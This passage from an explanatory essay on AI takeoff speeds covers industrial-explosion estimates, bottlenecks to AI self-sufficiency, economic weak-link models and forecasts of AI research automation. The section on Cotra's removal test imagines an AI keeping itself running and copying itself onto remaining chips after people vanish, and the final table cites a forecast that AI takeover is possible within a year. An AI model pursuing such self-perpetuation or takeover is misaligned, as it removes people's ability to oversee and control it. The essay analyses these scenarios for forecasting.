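The robots also need maintenance. Lee thinks a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out will never pay for itself. He uses Starship's delivery robots as a warning. When he saw them carrying lunches around a university campus, he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects that poor reliability, repair costs and thin profits held them back more than any missing technology.

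### If the people left

Cotra's removal test is to estimate how much output would fall if all the people disappeared. AI research may be close to the point where it could continue without people, though badly, but what Cotra calls AI production would stop. Production covers chips, chip factories, the companies that equip them, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

Electricity would probably fail first. Gas and coal plants need fuel, and when a safety system shuts one down, people have to find out why and restart it. Data centres have emergency diesel generators but typically store only enough fuel for a day or two.

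Suppose a data centre had its own solar panels and batteries, and its cooling kept working. If hardware problems occurred at the rate Meta recorded and each permanently disabled one chip, half the chips would be gone in about five years, or in about eight months if each problem disabled a whole eight-chip server. Resets would clear many faults, but pumps and batteries would fail too. The AI might run for months or a few years, on fewer and fewer chips. It could make its software more efficient to fit more copies of itself onto the remaining chips for a while, but it could not replace the failed ones.

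Restarting chip production would be harder still. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. Naur's second group of programmers had a similar problem, even though they could ask the first group for help. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

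The first reply is stronger for chip factories than for the rest of the supply chain, since fewer companies will pay to automate an obscure supplier's work. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the job, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such leftover tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

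In April 2026, Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy perhaps within another year. In January 2026, Cotra thought production could possibly become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not within ten, meaning that AI could keep itself running and growing if every person died. Planned Obsolescence argues that once research no longer needs people, the remaining steps are mainly installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee expects self-sufficient production to take much longer. His median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening.

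Some of this gap comes from a disagreement about intelligence. Cotra thinks very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work of making robots, their numbers could grow the way AI labour does in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this an "industrial explosion" in their paper of the same name. Factories, mines and machines would together make more of all three, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

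Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, watching them through cameras, advising them through earpieces and reorganising their factories. They estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also double the manual workforce, bringing the total gain to about tenfold. The threefold estimate comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, and some of that difference probably comes from better equipment and location, which AI advice can't supply. The gain would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so further growth would need robots.

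To estimate how fast robots and factories could double, Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing. In 2022 it added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output consisted of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing would double its stock of them in about two years, or about 1.4 years counting what the new factories would produce. The actual stock grows far more slowly because most factories make things like food and cars instead of more factories, and because they need human operators.

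Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with the value of a robot's work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which would normally pay for itself over ten years. If robots doubled every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in one. After allowing for this, and for cheaper labour, they again get a doubling time of about a year.

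They call the work a rough research note. Its main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Damon Binder reached a similar figure with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. This method suits the problem better because robot factories need mines and power stations to grow with them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* summarises his result as a doubling roughly every year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of factory robots took six years.

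Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and they estimate one to five doublings for robots. If costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would take 4.4 years, instead of ten years without any speedup, and would multiply the number of robots by about a thousand.

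The limit on how fast robots could multiply might be very high. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that robots could reach similar speeds before running out of energy, but they assume that ordinary cost trends continue through a billionfold increase in the number of robots, which is longer than anyone has seen a cost trend last.

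### Factories, parts, energy and permits

New factories take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The effect on growth can be written as

g = a × e^(−gL)

where g is the growth rate, a is how much new equipment each dollar of equipment makes in a year, and L is the delay before a new factory starts producing. With a at 0.48, the American manufacturing figure, the doubling times are:

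| Time to build a factory | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years |
| 9 months | 1.9 years |
| 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 years | 3.3 years |

Slow construction therefore delays an industrial explosion but doesn't prevent it. Chip factories are near the bottom of the table. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started full production there in late 2024.

Wear could slow the growth in the number of robots or even reverse it. If robots that never broke down would double in number every year, robots that lasted two years on average would take about 3.6 years to double, and robots that lasted one year would wear out faster than they could replace themselves. Repairs would help, but people or machines would have to do them. Lee's objection about durability is probably the most serious one to the idea of an industrial explosion.

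Robot parts look like less of an obstacle. About 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, and Denain and Rivière find that output has been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, since most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them that it could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, or fewer if the robots have dexterous hands, but makers can expand production without the clean rooms that chips require. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, without counting any help from the robots themselves.

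If Cotra's "tens of millions" of people means 30 million, and each robot works three shifts a day, 10 million robots could work the same hours. At the 2030 production rate, making that many would take one or two years. So the number of robots may matter less than whether they can do the work.

People disagree more about raw materials. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. But people made those changes while the economy grew by a few per cent a year, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. If the economy doubled every year, people would have to find substitutes much faster. AI might speed up that search, but it couldn't speed up the supply of ore.

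Energy sets a firmer limit, because an economy that used much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on. That limit is far off. Davidson and Hadshar imagine using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 500 times as much energy as people use now, or nine doublings. In the next few years, the problem is supplying each new data centre with power and connecting it to the grid.

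Governments can also refuse permits. Building a factory takes nine months in China and two years in the West, which suggests that much of the delay comes from choices about rules and organisation, and people could choose to build more slowly still. Cotra doubts that rules or habits would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that holds back its industry may face a rival that didn't, and military power depends heavily on physical output.

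## How fast the rest of the world would change

Faster AI research brings better models sooner, but most people will notice only when someone uses those models to create new medicines, products and factories. Better models do little to speed up much of that work.

### From a better model to a new drug

Suppose a new model designs a promising drug in an afternoon. Chemists still have to make it and test it in cells and animals. Human trials come next, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. A regulator then reviews the results, the company pays for a production line, and doctors have to learn about the drug and trust it enough to prescribe it.

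If developing a drug takes 12 years, including three to find the molecule, an AI that found it instantly would still leave patients waiting nine years. AI could also increase the number of drugs. If one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, and AI raised that to five in ten by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, but the first would still take nine years. Delays matter more when each advance depends on the one before, because the waiting times add up.

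Other products are delayed at different stages. A new battery needs months of charging and discharging to show how fast it wears out, and then it needs a factory. New software doesn't need that testing or a factory, but a company may have to retrain its staff and rearrange their jobs before it benefits much.

Expansion also takes money. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre campus costs about $41 billion. The American construction he projects would cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or highways took. He thinks power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matter as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips.

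Hurrying makes construction dearer. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy, includes this effect as

total cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

where I is the new equipment at its normal price, K is the existing stock, and a sets how expensive it is to rush. If a is two years, adding 10% to the stock in one year costs 10% more than the normal price, and doubling the stock in one year costs twice the normal price.

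People can also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI takes decades to spread in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem.

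### Years of progress in one year

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure of how quickly AI would change the physical world. The baseline is the average pace at which people have improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past 20 years. Cotra then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in those fields. The measure is how many years' worth of progress at the baseline pace those fields would then make in each calendar year.

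The fastest forecasts predict centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. People who make them expect a software intelligence explosion to come first, with little change in physical technology while it lasts. They think the resulting AI would be capable enough to quickly develop technologies such as molecular machines and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

Cotra's "slow takeoff" would still be very fast by ordinary standards. On this view, AI can't improve itself explosively through software alone, so the feedback loop also has to include robots, chip factories and power plants. People would see physical changes before AI could do all of science, and the world would become unrecognisable within years.

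At the low end of forecasts, AI makes research modestly faster, or only keeps it from slowing down as ideas get harder to find. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction hold this view, even if they expect very capable AI soon.

How fast the rest of the world would change depends heavily on how much of research is physical. Suppose thinking takes 60% of the time in a typical project, and experiments take the other 40%. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would fit 2.5 years of progress into one. To fit 100 years into one, it would also have to make the experiments 40 times as fast. It might simulate most of them, or run thousands at once. But running them at once doesn't help when the design of each depends on the result of the last.

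A country with a six-month lead in AI would gain 15 months of technological progress at the first pace and 50 years at the second. Cotra thinks this difference explains why people who agree that powerful AI is close can disagree so much about the danger.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

Economists generalize the argument about experiments. If an economy needs many different tasks, the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Charles Jones, whose equation for research is used in models of an intelligence explosion, calls these tasks weak links. His standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. In a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), he also points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

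Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP from those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third. The table shows the economy's resulting size as a multiple of its present size.

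| Elasticity (σ) | Software (2% of GDP) | Computer-based work (a third) | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

In the middle row, for example, output would rise by 43% if work done on computers became ten times as productive, and by 49% if it became a hundred times as productive. No further improvement could take the gain beyond 50%. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which puts the limit at about 18%.

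In practice, these gains would be larger, because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If AI did all the computer work, the people who used to do it could move to other jobs. If they raised the output of the remaining tasks by half, the economy in the middle row would grow to 2.25 times its present size instead of 1.5 times.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that automation spreads to new tasks over time, including research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business generally, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a March draft, but Jones and Tonetti published a revised version in November.

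Their history supports the idea that spreading machines to new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. If automation had stopped spreading in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. But they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks had passed from people to machines, a measurement they call heroic. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

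AI may cause harm before the last weak link is fixed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that breaking a single link can do great damage, so somebody could use an AI that excels only at software to attack the financial system long before AI has made the economy much richer.

### Why GATE gives much faster growth

In GATE, investment pays for computing power and research, which let AI do more tasks, with more "digital workers" on each one. Those workers increase output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's income to invest.

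In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30%, AI must be able to do about 50% to 70% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how much AI will be able to do, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to others. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

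GATE also has weak links, but its default elasticity is about 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's value, and automation happens much sooner. In a rough calculation with that elasticity, unlimited productivity in 30% of the economy raises output by 73%. If the workers and equipment this frees also increase the output of everything else in proportion, the economy grows to about 2.5 times its size. That is growth of 20% a year if it takes five years but only 3% a year if it takes 30, so people who agree about weak links could still expect very different growth rates if they disagree about timing.

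Potlogea and Ho don't take the dates in Epoch AI's GATE model literally. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They take the investment figure as some evidence that the world is investing too little. A more likely explanation for the gap is that GATE leaves out many of the delays that real investors face. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model assumes AI can replace people at every task without a body, although it would often need robots. GATE also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth.

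Other forecasts are spread across this range. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. RAND, an American research organisation, found that AI that can replace people completely adds an average of 3.8 percentage points more to annual growth than AI that only assists them.

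| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as in business generally | 2.5% by 2075 | 28 years |
| Moll and Imas, next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% | 14 to 18 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as in computing | almost 10% by 2040 | 7.6 years |
| GATE with brakes, 40% of tasks | 12% | 6 years |
| GATE without brakes, 30% of tasks | over 20% | under 4 years |
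| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% by 2040 | 2.6 years or less |

### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Firms, professions and governments have to change how they work before they can make full use of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of these changes, more than AI's abilities, will limit how fast society transforms. They still expect those abilities to improve quickly and call advanced AI transformative.

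Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who think superintelligence would quickly overcome every obstacle, and also with people who treat today's institutions as fixed. When somebody predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think people should then ask whether computer simulation or different rules could make testing faster. They don't claim that change has a fixed speed limit, and their argument would allow very fast change if institutions reformed quickly.

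In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that treating AI as a normal technology is right unless something such as recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. Even then, he doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work.

The main reply is that many delays come from work that AI could do. A regulator may need months to review a drug because its staff have thousands of pages to read. AI agents could read them in a day. They could also train a hospital's staff and rewrite its procedures. If an old company is slow to change, a new one could use AI from the start, with no old procedures to replace.

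*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) applies this reply to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would direct research at the tasks that delay the rest, because improving those pays best. The essay also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Companies can get more of these by buying compute, which would ease the shortage of human labour that slows growth.

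This reply works well for paperwork, design and administration, but less well when the delay is the time a disease takes to progress. AI might find a change in the blood after one year that predicts who will be alive after five, which would make later trials much shorter. But researchers would first have to follow patients for five years to confirm the prediction, unless old records could already confirm it. People also decide whether to let an agent review drugs, however well it can do so. They might allow it sooner if a rival country already did, or later after a failure like that of Epic's sepsis tool.

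### What AI has done to the economy so far

Building data centres has had a clearer effect on the American economy than using AI has. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Spending above the earlier trend is 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that goes to imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that the construction boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it.

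Both estimates cover only the extra spending. Furman sees signs that AI is also making people more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity looks small, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has older causes. The think tank EIG also notes that the pickup began when investment in AI was still small, though AI could be contributing to it now.

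American businesses are adopting AI quickly. The share using it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

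Most firms that use AI don't use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, even doubling what somebody gets done in that time would raise their total output by less than 4%. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three.

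In another survey, American executives reported that AI had already made their firms more productive. However, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains were smaller than perceived ones, much as the programmers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses in a Census survey last winter said AI had not affected their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

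### Why these figures cannot settle the dispute

The American data count against the fastest timetables. They show nothing like the 4.2% annual growth at the start of Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, or the 23% growth in GATE's default run for 2027. But an economy that will speed up later could look much like today's. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task and fades if they can't, yet the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

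Small effects now could also mean that the benefits are delayed. Companies that adopt a new technology often spend money on training and reorganisation before their output grows, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) points out that flat national figures fit both this explanation and the view that AI's benefits will stay modest.

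AI's effect on the economy is also hard to measure. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) explains that America's national accounts have no entry for AI, so statisticians must estimate its effect indirectly. An effect of a few tenths of a per cent is hard to separate from other changes in the economy. Even the adoption figures are not fully comparable over time, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 and, following an executive order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026.

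The main difficulty is that Cotra's question is about AI that can do all the intellectual work of science and engineering, while the surveys describe people who use today's AI for an hour or two a week. Slow adoption of a tool that needs an employee to operate it is weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt AI that could do the employee's whole job. Fast progress inside AI companies is also weak evidence that anybody can shorten a drug trial.

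Data on the delays would be more useful than GDP. Researchers could track how long drugs take to get from design to approval, how long new data centres wait for a power connection, and how long companies take to hand a whole job to a new model. If those times fell sharply as AI improved, that would support the view that AI workers can reduce the delays that hold them back. If the times stayed the same despite continued improvement in AI, Kapoor and colleagues would have the better case.

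## Forecasts of when it will happen

In November 2026, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, agreed that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027. Later that month Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. The forecasters disagree, but they are also predicting different events.

To estimate when AI will take over the programming and maintenance of machines, forecasters extend a trend, run a growth model, survey experts or use their own judgement. Most published dates combine several of these methods.

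### Extending a trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a measure that has grown steadily, its rate of growth, and the level at which the event counts as having happened. For the time horizon, the calculation is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required task length / current task length)

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated when AI would be able to do month-long tasks by extrapolating the growth in the length of tasks it can complete. GPT-5, which had just come out, could complete tasks that take people 25 minutes with an 80% success rate. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 400 times as long, so reaching it would take 8.6 doublings. If the task length doubled every 170 days, AI would succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time after about four years, in August 2029. Greenblatt thought automation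 might start to speed up AI research substantially around then.

Other doubling times were just as easy to defend. Greenblatt estimated about 210 days for the long run and about 135 for 2025. The Information later reported 3.6 months, or 110 days. The table starts from GPT-5's 25-minute task length and shows when AI would reach tasks of three lengths.

| Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work | Three years of work |
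|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2030 | August 2032 | July 2033 |
| 170 days | August 2029 | April 2031 | January 2032 |
| 135 days | October 2028 | February 2030 | September 2030 |
| 110 days | March 2028 | April 2029 | October 2029 |

The dates are up to five years apart, though they all come from one measure and one starting point.

Researchers can measure how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, but they can only guess how long those tasks must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed both estimates. It cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works there, also cut his estimate of the required length, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the trend holds steady from GPT-5's level, these changes bring the date forward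 by about two years. Kokotajlo's own median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The required task length might be much shorter than a year. Cotra points out that people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they routinely split a month-long project. If all long projects could be split this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

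Forecasts also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it predicts that AI will handle such tasks only if they would take a person hours or days.

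Because of these problems, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave more weight to the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecast extended the trend in the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the speed-up was 2 at the time, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that AI able to replace the programmers would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess would need about 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the arrival of such AI in May 2028.

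This method depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody knows. METR's repeat trial found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported 4 times. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and 4 moves it to September 2027.

Trends also don't always continue at the same rate. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the revenue of leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, not far below the world's current annual output. AI might make the economy much bigger by then, but the revenue trend alone is no reason to expect that.

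### Running a growth model

Growth models include the feedback loop between AI and AI research, which simple extrapolations leave out. The AI Futures Project's model starts with assumptions about computing power and research staff, estimates how much of the research AI can do at each level of ability, and calculates how much sooner the next improvement arrives. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

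Leaving out one real delay can make a forecast too fast. Until August 2026, this model left out the time needed to train a new AI before software improvements could take effect. Adding that time lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress.

The model's forecast then turned out to be too slow. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that speed-up. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for AI to take over AI research was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

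This filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound. But simulations from the unlikely end of the range tend to have extreme values for some quantities, and those values may only compensate for something the model gets wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because extrapolating trends in the time horizon, the coding speed-up and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, but he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. AI Futures Project says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may still have been biased towards what they already believed.

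### Surveying experts

A survey averages out the quirks of any one forecaster, but not mistakes that most experts share. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), but AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

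Forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on what the respondents know. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These answers are very hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, yet people can quote either date as the survey's forecast.

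The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) to predict specific results that will be known within a few years, so their accuracy can be checked. But accurate predictions of next year's test scores do not guarantee good judgement about when AI will run its own research, since nobody has seen that happen before.

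### Individual judgement

After running their models, the AI Futures Project's forecasters read as many arguments as they can, decide how much weight each deserves, and adjust the results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this "intuition" and treats it as an essential part of forecasting. It lets forecasters allow for things no model includes, but other people cannot easily check it.

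It can also be unstable. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives past medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
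| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By November 2026, both forecasters thought that AI able to automate all office work might well arrive before 2028. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but anyone whose date moves by years within months has good reason to give a wide range. Lifland gave one in August, with an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070 for AI that could replace a company's programmers.

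Even with experience, it is hard to tell which forecasts are more accurate. In 2025, Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it and predicted 2030 instead. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. Three months later, Lifland expected AI to take over all of AI research in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

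In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader gave early 2031 as their median forecast for the full automation of AI research. After more thought, they withdrew the comparison they had made with other forecasters, adding, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

### What the early forecasts got right

In 1965, I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. In 1978, Moravec estimated that the computers then used in AI research were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought better electronics could close the gap in ten years.

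Twenty years later, Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) moved the date to the 2020s. He compared the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, then scaled up to the size of the whole brain. This gave 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. That was roughly a hundred times his earlier estimate, and it added about seven years to the forecast at the rate computers were then improving. He also thought by then that nobody would use a supercomputer to do what a person could do, so human-like machines would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000.

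Moravec's second hardware forecast was quite good on the price of computing power, but his method could not predict how much of it human ability would require. By 2025, the best graphics cards for home computers could do about 100 trillion simple calculations a second, though they cost around $2,000. A computer with one of these cards is still not as capable as a person. The leading AI models run on many much faster chips, and training them takes far more.

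He also correctly predicted that large computers at a factory would do the training and that each robot would then receive a copy of what they had learned. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, and chess and proving theorems would be next. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected to stay dry for up to another half century. AI did get very good at mathematics while robots were still struggling to screw in light bulbs, but it learned to hold a conversation much sooner than he expected.

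In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if machines surpassed human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. They did not do so before 2005, as he expected, and they could still do so by 2030.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones that appear in many recent forecasts. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all office work. The first two milestones resemble what Cotra calls parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.

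Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their latest forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback, gave his in talks and an interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year; medians later |
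| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
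| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

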